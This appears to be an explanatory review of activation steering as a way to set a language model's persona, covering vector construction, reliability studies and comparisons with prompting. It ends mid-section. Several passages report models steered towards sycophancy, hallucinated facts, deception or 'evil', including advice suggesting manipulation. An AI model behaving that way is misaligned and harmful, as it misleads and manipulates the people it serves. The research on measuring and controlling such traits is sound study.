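# Can Activation Steering Reliably Control an AI Model's Persona?

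## What persona steering is and what reliable control requires

Persona steering sets a language model's character, such as how warm, flattering or formal its answers are, by changing numbers inside the model while it writes. The model's weights, which are set in training, do not change. Persona steering is one use of activation steering, which researchers have also tried on truthfulness, refusals and political slant. Activation steering took its present form around 2023, when several research groups found that adding a single list of numbers to a model's internal state could push its answers towards a behaviour, and that subtracting the list could push them away from it. In 2025 Chen and colleagues applied the idea to character traits, calling the lists "persona vectors", and much of the later work on personas builds on their method.

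The word "persona" has no settled definition. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) observe in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* that researchers use it interchangeably with trait, role and character. Their working definition is a behavioural disposition that one can describe in plain language and score with a written rubric. It helps to distinguish a persona, the whole character that a model presents in its answers, from a trait, which is one tendency within it, such as humour or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Scores for either depend on the rubric, so when a paper reports that steering made a model 30 points more sycophantic, the figure applies only to the rubric used.

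### Three ways to set a character

Suppose a company wants its homework assistant to be patient and a little funny. The easiest option is a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before the conversation. This changes only the model's input, because the model processes the instructions as text, along with whatever the user types afterwards.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on example answers or on preferences between answers. When the aim is a lasting persona, developers call this character training. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of model training, considers it the core method behind the default personalities of the leading models. In one example from the book, a user asks Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, where to buy steroids. The original model declines in one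 short sentence. Versions with character training also decline, but the sarcastic one jokes about the user becoming the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, while the caring one gently suggests healthier approaches.

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for each token it reads or writes, without changing the prompt or the weights. The developer can turn the change up, down or off between requests. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give the usual case for steering in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, which is that prompting has no explicit mechanism for continuously adjusting the strength of a behaviour and fine-tuning requires extra training. Lambert adds that one set of weights could serve many users, each with a different personality setting. But steering requires access to the model's internals, which a customer who only sends text to a company's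 servers does not have.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In the models that steering researchers mostly use, each vector has thousands of numbers and passes through a few dozen layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

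The residual stream is the running vector that every layer reads and adds to. Each layer contains attention, which moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP. An early account in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability articles, describes both components as "reading" from the stream and "writing" to it by addition. This makes steering mechanically easy, because if a developer adds a vector of the right length after layer 13, layer 14 receives the sum just as if layer 13 had written it. But the later layers process the altered sum in complicated ways, so the developer has to test whether the answer comes out funnier or merely garbled.

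### Computing a steering vector

The simplest way to make a steering vector is to compare two prompts. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes how Activation Addition, one of the first methods, runs a single contrasting pair of prompts through the model, subtracts one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer, and adds the difference back at one token position during generation. The two prompts will differ in more than the intended trait, so the vector also captures many unrelated differences.

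Contrastive activation addition reduces the noise by averaging over many pairs. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, using Meta's open model Llama 2 and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or modification). They used multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, where answer A consents and answer B does not. They fed each question to the model twice, once ending with the letter for the wanted behaviour and once with the other letter, so the two texts differed by a single token. Then they recorded the activations at that letter and averaged the differences over all the pairs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) still builds its vectors this way.

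Persona vectors use whole answers in place of single letters, but the arithmetic is the same difference of means:

$$v = \text{mean activation on trait-showing answers} - \text{mean activation on trait-suppressing answers}$$

While the model writes, the developer replaces each activation $h$ at the chosen layer with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ is the steering strength, also called the coefficient. A positive value pushes the model towards the trait and a negative value pushes it away.

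For example, suppose a model's activations have only two numbers each. Two funny answers produce the activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), and two dry answers produce (1, 2) and (3, 0). The funny mean is (5, 2) and the dry mean is (2, 1), so the difference is $v$ = (3, 1). Partway through a new answer, the model's activation is (2, 2).

| Steering strength α | New activation | Position along the humour direction |
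|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, 1) | −0.63 |
| 0 | (2, 2) | 2.53 |
| 0.5 | (3.5, 2.5) | 4.11 |
| 1 | (5, 3) | 5.69 |

The last column is the projection of the activation onto $v$, or how far along the humour direction it lies. Each unit of strength adds 3.16, the length of $v$, to the projection regardless of its starting value, so an answer that was already funny gets the same push as a solemn one. Activation capping, a variant, acts only when the activation passes a set limit. Lambert notes that the projection can also serve as a monitor, because its value at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, predicts how strongly the trait will show in the answer.

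Suppose we add a second vector, (−1, 2) for formality, at strength 1 on top of the humour vector at strength 1. The activation becomes (4, 5), and its position along the humour direction falls from 5.69 to 5.38. The two vectors are not quite perpendicular, so adding formality slightly reduces humour. A formality vector of (−1, 3) would be perpendicular to the humour vector and would leave that position unchanged.

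Steering strengths from different papers can't be compared directly, because the vectors differ in length and so do the activations they alter. Moskvoretskii and colleagues partly solve this by scaling $v$ to length 1 and then multiplying it by the average length of the model's activations at that layer. A strength of 0.5 then adds a vector half as long as the average activation. This standardizes the size of the change to the activations, but not its effect on how funny the answers are.

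### From a trait description to a persona vector

The method of Chen and colleagues starts from a description of a trait and automates most of what follows. Lambert, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, and Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, all restate or reuse it, with small differences:

1. The researcher gives a strong language model the name of a trait and a short description, for example that sycophancy is excessive agreeableness and flattery. That model writes pairs of system prompts, one that calls for the trait and one that suppresses it.
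2. The target model answers a set of extraction questions under both kinds of instruction. The questions have to give the trait room to appear. A standard one for "evil" asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. Moskvoretskii and colleagues cross 20 questions with five phrasings of the instruction, which yields 100 answers per persona.
3. A judge model, a separate language model with a written rubric, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and again for coherence. The researcher keeps only the answers that pass on both scores.
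4. For each remaining answer, the researcher averages the residual-stream activations over all the tokens of the answer, and then takes the difference of means at every candidate layer.
5. The researcher tries the resulting vectors at several layers and strengths, and settles on a layer where the trait responds strongly and on a strength that leaves the answers coherent. Zeng and colleagues sweep α from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5. They put the cost of an exhaustive sweep at around 10 GPU-hours per trait.
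6. A fresh set of held-out questions, which played no part in the earlier steps, measures the effect.

In step 2, the pipeline works only if the target model writes answers that show the trait. When Zeng and colleagues put the word "evil" in the system prompt of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, it refused to write any evil answers, so there were no trait-showing answers to average. A developer who wants to suppress a trait may therefore find the vector hardest to build in a model whose safety training already discourages the trait.

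How well steering works depends a good deal on the choice of layer. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and found the largest effects at and around layer 13. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that steering tends to work best in the middle of the network, and one broad comparison that covered sycophancy, refusal and hallucination found that the best layer was the 15th of 28. Nobody has a good explanation yet for why the middle layers work best.

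### What the judge's score means

Almost every number in this field comes from a judge model. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) use GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. They average all the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it. If the judge gives 80 a probability of 70% and 60 a probability of 30%, the answer scores 74. This yields finer gradations than a single number from the judge would.

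Coherence measures only whether an answer is intelligible, not whether it is true or safe. Jin and colleagues used a difference-of-means vector to steer the open model Qwen3-8B towards hallucination (inventing facts). The trait score reached 98.7 while mean coherence stayed at 75 or above, their minimum for a usable answer, so the answers were readable but almost entirely fabricated.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found high agreement between their judge and human ratings. Zeng and colleagues had two different judges score the same steered answers from a third model, and the curves for evil, hallucination and sycophancy had similar shapes. These results support trusting judges on trends in a few vivid traits, but they are weaker evidence for fine distinctions, such as 55 versus 60 on patience. Scales also vary between papers. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses a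 scale from 1 to 4, and Yang and colleagues use 0 to 2, so a one-point gain can be trivial on one scale and large on another.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Steering makes sense only if traits behave something like directions in activation space, an idea researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. Chris Olah's note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) separates two claims that earlier writing had conflated and settles on the mathematical one, which has two parts. The first is that intensity is scaling, so more of a feature means a longer vector in the same direction. The second is that composition is addition, so the model represents two features present together by the sum of their vectors. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) gives the same two conditions. The other claim Olah distinguishes is that each feature takes up just one dimension. He thinks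 it matters less because most methods would still work with small changes if it were false.

If intensity is scaling, a developer who turns up α should get a stronger trait, not a different one. If composition is addition, the developer can build a persona by adding up traits, each with its own strength. There is some direct evidence for both. In *PERSONA* (2026), Feng and colleagues built ten vectors, one for each end of the Big Five personality dimensions. Lambert reports that for nine of the ten, a straight line accounted for more than 94% of the variation in measured personality as the strength changed. Adding the "outgoing" and "inventive" vectors together raised both intended traits, but extraversion rose by 1.13 and openness by only 0.20.

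The hypothesis has a strong version (all features are linear) and a weak one (some are). Lee and colleagues argue that neither is much use as it stands. The strong version is false, since models appear to represent days of the week as a circle, for example. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a feature that fails the test isn't one of the linear ones. Lee and colleagues propose limiting the claim to one feature, at one layer of one model, on one set of inputs. The result can also depend on how the feature is described. In a small model trained on the board game Othello, a simple linear readout correctly distinguished black stones from white only 62–75% of the time, but "my stone" from "your stone" 99% of the time.

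Lee and colleagues also distinguish between detecting a feature in a model's activations and showing that the model uses it to produce its output. A detector might identify sycophancy perfectly at some layer, while steering along the same direction has no effect. Detecting a persona trait is therefore not evidence that steering can control it, which has to be tested separately.

### What reliable control requires

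Early demonstrations mostly showed that steering can work. For example, strengthening the sycophancy vector in Llama 2 makes the model agree that eating only dessert is a great idea. A product needs more reliable control, and *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful starting definition. It chooses a steering strength once, on separate calibration data, and holds it fixed while checking whether the behaviour moves as intended, whether the model keeps its general abilities, and whether the effect survives changes to the prompt. The fixed strength matters because a deployed system can't retune itself for each new phrasing. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, contrastive activation addition raised the benchmark's control score for hallucination from 0.59 to 0.78, but the steered score dropped to 0.67 after a change to the role that the prompt assigned to the model.

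For a persona the list has to be somewhat longer. Six requirements follow, beginning with the one that averages hide most easily.

**Effect on each input.** Steering should move the trait in the intended direction on every question, or nearly every one. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) notes that effects can vary substantially across prompts, and a mean score can hide this completely. Suppose a developer asks for humour at 60 out of 100. If one system gives ten answers that all score 60, and another gives six that score 100 and four that score 0, both average 60. Jin and colleagues state that a requested intensity in their system is a target for the population mean, which they estimate from ten answers to each of ten questions. Controlling the mean is enough for a researcher comparing groups of answers. But a user sees one answer at a time, and controlling a single answer would also require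 a narrow spread, both between questions and between repeated answers to the same question.

Reliable control requires **graded intensity**, meaning that a developer should be able to get a little of a trait or a moderate amount. Raising the coefficient α usually raises the trait score. In Lambert's illustration, a model with the "evil" vector at 0.5 gives slightly less ethical advice, at 1.5 suggests manipulation, and at 2.5 produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm. But as Jin and colleagues point out, a given coefficient does not correspond to a fixed amount of behaviour, because the same value can produce different amounts of different traits. Someone therefore has to calibrate it first by measuring how each trait changes with α. Lambert also mentions research in which a higher coefficient eventually weakened the effect.

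Reliable control requires **reproducibility**, meaning that the same recipe should give a similar persona in another model and in the next version of the same model. In tests by Ding and colleagues, the method that added 0.19 to the hallucination score on Llama-2-7B-Chat added only 0.06 on Qwen2.5-7B. Companies replace their models often, and a vector is specific to the activations of the model that produced it, so reproducibility determines whether extraction and calibration can be done once or must be repeated.

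**Stability over a conversation.** The persona should be recognisably the same at turn 30 as at turn 1. Most of the tests described so far use a single question and answer, so they can't detect persona drift, which is a model's gradual departure from its intended character during a conversation.

**Effect on conduct.** A model with a cautious persona should sound cautious and also act cautiously when it runs code or spends money. The standard pipeline does not check how the model acts. Zeng and colleagues test even the "agentic" traits in their inventory, such as resourcefulness, with questions of the form "How would you proceed?" The model answers in words, and a judge scores the answer.

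**Loss of quality.** A persona is of little use if the assistant gets worse at its job. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2023 that large multipliers degraded the text, so they restricted the range. Steering can also shift other traits, like the lost humour in the toy example. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* measures these shifts by steering one behaviour at a time and scoring every answer on all 67 behaviours in its set, which takes about 128,000 answers per model. Any large change to a model's activations disturbs the model, so a change in behaviour may not come from the trait direction. *How Far Can You Steer?* checks for this with control vectors of the same length and with vectors built from shuffled labels.

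All six requirements need prompting as a baseline, because a developer could always have written a prompt instead. An early comparison favoured combining prompting with steering. Panickssery and colleagues found that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 with no intervention, 0.79 with a system prompt that asked for corrigibility, 0.83 with steering alone and 0.93 with both. Steering towards sycophancy, however, lowered the sycophancy score from 0.63 to 0.60.

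The broader comparison by Yang and colleagues is less favorable to steering. They tested 23 methods on two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model family from Google, and scored both the intended change and the side effects. No steering method expressed the target more strongly than their best prompting baseline without also doing more damage overall. On the smaller model, with scores from 0 to 2, the plain difference of means raised expression of the target by 0.31 and lowered fluency by 0.26, whereas the prompt raised expression by 0.96 and lowered fluency by 0.01. The strongest learned method beat the prompt on expression, at 1.31, but its answers strayed from the user's instruction about four times as much. The targets were 500 assorted concepts rather than character traits, and Gemma 2 dates from 2024, so the exact figures may not carry over to personas in current models. Even so, steering has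 to offer something that a well-written prompt doesn't, and its adjustable strength is the most plausible candidate.

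## How one steering vector fares across 36 behaviours

Early papers on activation steering mostly reported the average effect over many questions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at the effect on individual questions. They built vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions on two models and found that, for several behaviours, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions.

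Joschka Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tries to explain why. It covers only Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model far weaker than today's, so its failure rates are a poor guide to what a developer would see now. The thesis is more useful as evidence about mechanism, because developers still steer by adding a fixed vector, and it compares the activations behind behaviours that respond well to this with those behind behaviours that don't.

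### Scoring the effect on one question

The 36 datasets in the thesis come from a collection that a language model wrote to probe assistants' personalities, political attitudes and risky tendencies. Each contains 1,000 questions with two possible answers, one of which fits the behaviour. In the short-sightedness dataset, for instance, one question offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, and taking the 10 dollars fits the behaviour. For each behaviour, Braun computed a difference-of-means vector from 250 questions, added it at layer 13 with a strength of 1, and tested it on 500 other questions.

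The score uses logits, the raw numbers that a model assigns to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. For a question $x$, let $y^+$ be the answer that fits the behaviour and $y^-$ the other one. The model's leaning towards the behaviour is

$$m(x) = \text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-)$$

and the effect of steering on that question is

$$\Delta m(x) = m_{\text{steered}}(x) - m_{\text{unsteered}}(x)$$

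Suppose the model gives "10 dollars now" a logit of 2 and "100 dollars later" a logit of 3. Its leaning is −1, which gives the short-sighted answer a 27% chance if we count only these two options. If steering changes the logits to 2.5 and 2.8, the leaning becomes −0.3 and the chance rises to 43%. The effect is +0.7, which counts as a success on this measure even though "100 dollars later" is still the more likely answer.

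Effect size is the average of $\Delta m$ over the test questions. Unreliability is the share of questions for which $\Delta m$ is negative, which Tan and colleagues call anti-steerable. $\Delta m$ is computed directly from the logits, so randomness in sampling answers doesn't affect it. But even a tiny decrease makes a question count as anti-steerable. A vector that only added noise would make about half of the questions anti-steerable, so a rate of 50% means that steering has no consistent effect, not that it reliably produces the opposite.

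### How often steering goes the wrong way

On average, steering in Braun's experiments moved the model towards the intended behaviour, but on about a third of all test questions it moved the model away. That share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least reliable.

The six most steerable behaviours had average effects between 2.12 and 3.15, depending on how Braun built the vector. A shift of that size would raise the probability of the intended answer from 50% to about 90% or more. Even for these behaviours, steering moved the model away from the intended answer on 9.5% to 22.5% of questions. For the six least steerable behaviours, it did so on about half of the questions, and some vectors had a negative average effect.

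Some of this variation comes from the quiz format. Tan and colleagues found that a vector often works better when the intended answer has a particular letter or is "Yes". The favoured letter differs between behaviours. This bias appeared even though the researchers had balanced the letters in the training data. A persona vector for a chatbot that writes whole paragraphs wouldn't have this exact problem. For many datasets, though, the letter and the "Yes" or "No" left most of the variation between questions unexplained.

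Suppose a shop steers its customer-service assistant towards warmth, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 with and without steering. This table uses invented messages and numbers to show what such a mixture would look like.

| Customer's message | Change in warmth |
|---|---|
| Thanks the shop for yesterday's help | +30 |
| Asks for birthday gift ideas | +26 |
| Can't reset a password | +22 |
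| Asks about opening hours | +18 |
| Reports a late parcel | +15 |
| Wants to compare two products | +12 |
| Needs a copy of an invoice | +9 |
| Disputes a charge | −6 |
| Wants to cancel an order | −10 |
| Asks to close a dead relative's account | −16 |
| **Average** | **+10** |

Steering made three of the ten answers colder, including the one where warmth matters most, but a developer who looked only at the average would conclude that it works. If the shop handles a million messages a day in these proportions, steering makes 300,000 answers colder. Some customers get more of these than others, since someone with a billing dispute may send several messages of the same kind and get a colder reply to each.

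A higher strength wouldn't help. If the effects grew in proportion, doubling the strength would raise the average to +20 but also push the worst case from −16 to −32. The shop would have to test each kind of message separately or look at the share of answers that got worse.

### Two predictors of reliability

Braun found two properties of the training data that predict how well a behaviour will steer. One is how closely the training examples agree on a direction. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the two activations for training question $i$, so that the steering vector $v$ is the average of all the $d_i$. Agreement is the average cosine similarity between each difference and the vector:

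$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{d_i \cdot v}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means a difference points exactly along the vector, 0 means it is perpendicular, and −1 means it points the opposite way.

For example, the differences (4, 1) and (4, −1) average to (4, 0), and their mean cosine with that average is 0.97. The differences (1, 4) and (1, −4) average to (1, 0), with a mean cosine of only 0.24. All four differences have the same length, but the second average is a quarter as long as the first because its larger components, 4 and −4, cancel out.

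The same cancellation appears in the real data. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If the differences within a dataset are about equally long, their mean cosine with the steering vector is roughly the inverse of that ratio, or about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and below 0.25 for the least. So even for the most steerable behaviours, a typical difference points about 60 degrees away from the steering vector.

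Behaviours with higher agreement had larger effects and fewer reversals on the test questions. The link with effect size is partly mechanical, because Braun used a strength of 1 for every behaviour, so behaviours with shorter vectors got a weaker push. But weakening a push doesn't change its direction, so the difference in vector length can't easily explain why behaviours with low agreement had more reversals.

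The other predictor is how well the vector separates the two kinds of training example. Braun projected every activation onto the line through the two means and computed the discriminability index:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average positions of the fitting and non-fitting examples on the line, and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.25, $d'$ is 8 and the groups hardly overlap. If both standard deviations are 1 instead, $d'$ is 2, and about 16% of each group would lie on the wrong side of the midpoint, assuming the groups are bell-shaped. Behaviours with a higher $d'$ also had larger effects and fewer reversals.

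Braun's explanation is that a fixed vector works well only for behaviours that the model represents along roughly a single direction. When different questions need different directions, a vector that averages them works well for few of the questions. Braun concedes that the evidence is correlational, since researchers can't yet change how a model represents a behaviour and check whether steering improves.

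As a supporting check, Braun also trained two standard linear classifiers on the activations, and they separated the examples almost perfectly even for behaviours that steer badly. This is weak evidence that averaging missed a better direction, because each activation has 4,096 numbers and each classifier was trained on only 1,000 examples. With so many more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can separate almost any labelling of its own training data, including a random one.

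### Seven ways to build the vector

To test whether better training prompts would fix the problem, Braun varied whether the prompt ends with the answer letter, whether it includes an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and whether it starts with five worked examples. Every combination that uses at least one of these elements gives a usable contrast, which makes seven prompt types.

The seven prompt types produced different vectors. Cosine similarity between two vectors for the same behaviour, built from the same questions, ranged from 0.07, which is nearly perpendicular, to 0.86. Their steering results were much more alike. All seven had a positive average effect, none was clearly best, and each had the opposite of the intended effect on between 29% and 43% of the test questions. Behaviours that steered well with one prompt type tended to steer well with the others.

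This is why Braun concludes that better training data won't fix the problem. More data of the same kind probably won't either. For most datasets, a vector from 150 questions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with a vector from 500, so adding questions changed the average little.

Adding an instruction to the prompts made the training differences agree much more closely with one another but didn't make steering more reliable. This is probably because the same instruction appears in every pair and pulls all the differences the same way, whether or not that way controls the behaviour. So although agreement can help a developer guess which behaviours will steer well, rewriting the prompts to raise it may not improve steering. The vector from one prompt type could also steer the answer to a question the wrong way while the vector from another steered it the right way, so many of the reversals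 can't be a fixed property of the question.

The experiment is also narrow. All seven prompt types used the same underlying questions, so it is stronger evidence against rewording the prompts than against writing better questions. In a shorter paper with the same main results, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) expect the findings to carry over to other methods that add a fixed vector, but they are unsure about methods that also rotate or rescale the activations.

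Developers will also change the prompt after building a vector, for instance by writing a new system prompt. Tan and colleagues tested this by adding instructions for or against the behaviour when they used the vector. Behaviours that steered well under the original prompt mostly still steered well under the new one, with a rank correlation of 0.89 on Llama 2 and 0.69 on the Qwen model, though the effects were smaller on average. Vectors also tended to transfer worse when the new prompt changed the model's usual behaviour. This correlation was weak, but it is inconvenient because steering is often meant to produce behaviour the model doesn't normally show.

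### Fifty behaviours in written answers

A multiple-choice test measures one token, whereas a persona has to come through in whole answers. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and had GPT-4.1 score the written answers from 0 to 100. They followed the persona-vector recipe at layer 15 and compared the results with a one-line prompt of the form "You are a pirate". Their average trait scores for four of the five categories were:

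| Category | Examples | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | extraversion, neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour | sycophancy, deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types | pirate, vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results in the fifth category, style and format, varied widely. Steering could produce double spacing, for example, but was often worse than a prompt at producing capital letters.

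Bas and Novak's explanation is that steering can adjust a general disposition but can't supply knowledge. To answer as Marie Curie, a model has to draw on facts about her life and work, and naming her in a prompt elicits those facts directly. A vector averaged over many answers may capture little beyond a tone of voice. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. They used one layer for all 50 behaviours, and a different layer might suit public figures better.

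The paper is also inconsistent about personality traits. In its description of the strength experiment, their peak scores are lower than those of character types and style cues, but in its category averages, personality traits score highest. The poor result for public figures is easier to trust because it appears in both places.

As Bas and Novak raised the steering strength from 1 to 20, trait scores rose, peaked at low or moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout. Across all trials, steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance. Prompted answers averaged about 88 for coherence, and the two prompted models averaged 78.6 and 82.4 for relevance. The steered averages may include strengths that no developer would choose, so they probably overstate the damage at a sensible setting. Still, a model can score high on a trait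 by expressing it while ignoring the user's question.

The best steering strength depended on the amount of training data, as the paper illustrates with the vegan persona. With few examples, results peaked at a low strength, while with more examples the model tolerated stronger steering before its answers degraded. More data can therefore widen the usable range of strengths, even if it doesn't make the direction suit every question.

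Bas and Novak also tested whether separation between positive and negative examples predicts success, and found no relationship (a correlation of −0.045 across the 50 behaviours). This seems to contradict Braun, but the two studies measured different things:

- **Separation.** Braun's $d'$ divides the gap between the groups by their spread. Bas and Novak used the raw gap. The two cases worked out above, with $d'$ of 8 and 2, have the same raw gap of 2, so their measure couldn't have told them apart.
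- **Success.** Braun measured the change that steering caused. Bas and Novak used the trait score after steering, which can be high because the model already showed the trait.
- **Task.** Braun's model picked one of two answers at a fixed strength. Bas and Novak's wrote full answers at many strengths, some of which wrecked the text.

Either of the first two differences could hide a real relationship. The null result is good evidence that a developer can't choose behaviours by looking at the raw gap, but it doesn't test Braun's two predictors on written answers. Someone could test them with little effort by computing agreement and $d'$ for the 50 behaviours and comparing them with the change in trait score.

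### Adapting the push to each input

The natural response to these results is to adjust the steering for each input, but simply increasing its strength on the inputs that respond least can make the output worse. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts barely responded at ordinary strengths. A strength of 8 moved nearly all of them, but the text was often incoherent or off topic.

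Another option is to change the layer where the vector is applied. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) found that the best layer varies a good deal between inputs. They trained a model to choose the layer based on the input. Across several models and behaviours, this worked better than steering at a fixed layer, including on inputs unlike the training data.

Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, choose several layers to steer for each question. They tested six traits, such as conscientiousness and a desire to create allies, with yes-or-no questions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B. To see how much this choice could help, they tried all 4,960 three-layer combinations on every question and kept the best one. The search requires knowing which answer fits the trait, so its result is only an upper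 bound.

Their usable system has three parts. A small network reads the prompt and ranks the layers. A classifier predicts whether "yes" or "no" fits the trait. A stopping rule then adds layers one at a time, up to five, until another layer no longer helps.

Steering at the three layers the network chose for each question achieved 93% of the best possible gain on the Llama model and 65% on Aya, excluding questions where the model already gave the fitting answer a probability of at least 99%. For conscientiousness on Aya, a standard fixed set of layers lowered the probability of the fitting answer by 9.1 percentage points, while layers chosen for each question raised it by 26.2. A fixed set that the researchers picked with knowledge of the answers raised it by 39.2, so choosing layers for each question isn't always best.

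The full system's clearer benefit was that it never pushed the average for any trait below its unsteered level. The standard fixed set did so in eight of 36 combinations of trait, model and number of layers. Steering five layers at once with the fixed set chosen using knowledge of the answers made 249 right answers wrong and corrected only 228 wrong ones.

There are three important limits:

1. Some inputs didn't respond to anything. Of 206 questions where the model leaned strongly against the trait, no method flipped 155, and that includes the exhaustive search.
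2. The system needs separate training for each trait and model, and Nelwan and Wicaksono didn't test it on new traits.
3. The classifier picked the fitting answer on about 97% of questions. On this test, a developer could skip steering and print the classifier's answer. Open conversation has no single fitting answer for a classifier to predict, and that is where a persona needs the help.

Another option is to change the direction itself. *Fleet Pilot* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, FleetPilot, that builds a store of vectors from each user's past interactions. For each past exchange, the system runs the same question and response through the model twice, once with context from that user's history and once with context from other people's, and saves the difference in activations. When a new query arrives, it finds the most similar past exchanges, averages their vectors and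 adds the result.

FleetPilot beat the other methods in the comparison, though often narrowly. In writing headlines in a particular author's style, it scored 0.182 for word overlap with the real headline, versus 0.171 for the best persona-vector baseline and 0.167 for the best prompt with examples. In choosing the right web function for a user, it was 85.7% accurate, versus 85.0% for the best rival steering method and 84.2% for prompting. It slowed generation by about 6–16% and needed less than 1 MB of storage per user, versus about 18 MB for a small fine-tuned add-on.

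These tasks measure whether the model matches what a user wrote or wanted, not whether it holds a trait at a chosen level. FleetPilot also puts retrieved history in the prompt, so steering accounts for only part of its performance. Du and colleagues report averages over 200 users, which could hide users whose results got worse with steering, just as the shop's average hid its coldest replies.

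## Requesting a set intensity in the Persona Dosing experiment

A developer who wants a slightly funny homework assistant has to turn "slightly" into a number. Steering strength is an unreliable measure because the same strength can make one model barely funny and another joke constantly. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin and colleagues measure the effect of each strength in advance, so a researcher can ask for a trait score of 60 and look up the strength that should produce it.

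### Why the raw strength isn't enough

Jin and colleagues needed different strengths to reach the same score, depending on the trait and the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, a score of 60 required a strength of 0.54 for sycophancy and 2.86 for apathy. A sycophancy score of 40 required 0.38 on Llama, 0.30 on Gemma-3-4B and 1.11 on Qwen3-8B. Judging by Gemma's results at nearby strengths, a developer who used the Qwen setting on Gemma would get a score of about 73 instead of 40.

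The strength that plain steering vectors need can differ even more between models. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce sycophancy with vectors for critical roles. On a Gemma model, their effect was already distinguishable from that of random vectors at a strength of 1,000 and was largest at 2,000. On a Qwen model, these vectors matched contrastive activation addition at around 200, and some conditions had already degraded at 500. Some of this gap may only reflect differences in the length of the vectors and activations.

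A higher strength can also produce less of the trait, as Bas and Novak found across their 50 behaviours. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), another version of that study, adds that a minority of traits, mostly formatting and style, did benefit from stronger steering. So the curve of trait score against strength differs between traits in shape as well as scale. Where the curve rises and then falls, two strengths can give the same score, and the higher one will usually give worse text.

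### How PersonaDose turns a request into a strength

PersonaDose, the system in the experiment, combines a controller, which is a small trained network that changes the model's activations, with a measured curve used to set how strongly to apply it. To make the controller's training data, Jin and colleagues gave each model system prompts that called for a trait and kept answers that scored at least 50 for it. They collected 150 answers for each of seven traits, plus 200 general examples. The controller then learned to make the model write such answers from a short description of the trait, with the model's own weights frozen. None of the examples had a target score, so the controller learned to produce traits such as sycophancy, but not at a requested score such as 40.

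A steering vector adds the same numbers to every activation. The controller instead computes a direction from the current activation $h$, the trait description $c$ and the time $t$, moves the activation a little, and computes a new direction from where it has arrived. Jin and colleagues write this as a flow:

$$\frac{dh(t)}{dt} = v_\theta(h(t), t, c)$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the network's output, a velocity. The flow time $T$ is how long the activation follows the flow, and it serves as the steering strength. The system approximates the path with three straight steps, known as Euler steps:

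$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{3}\, v_\theta\!\left(h_k, \tfrac{kT}{3}, c\right), \qquad k = 0, 1, 2$$

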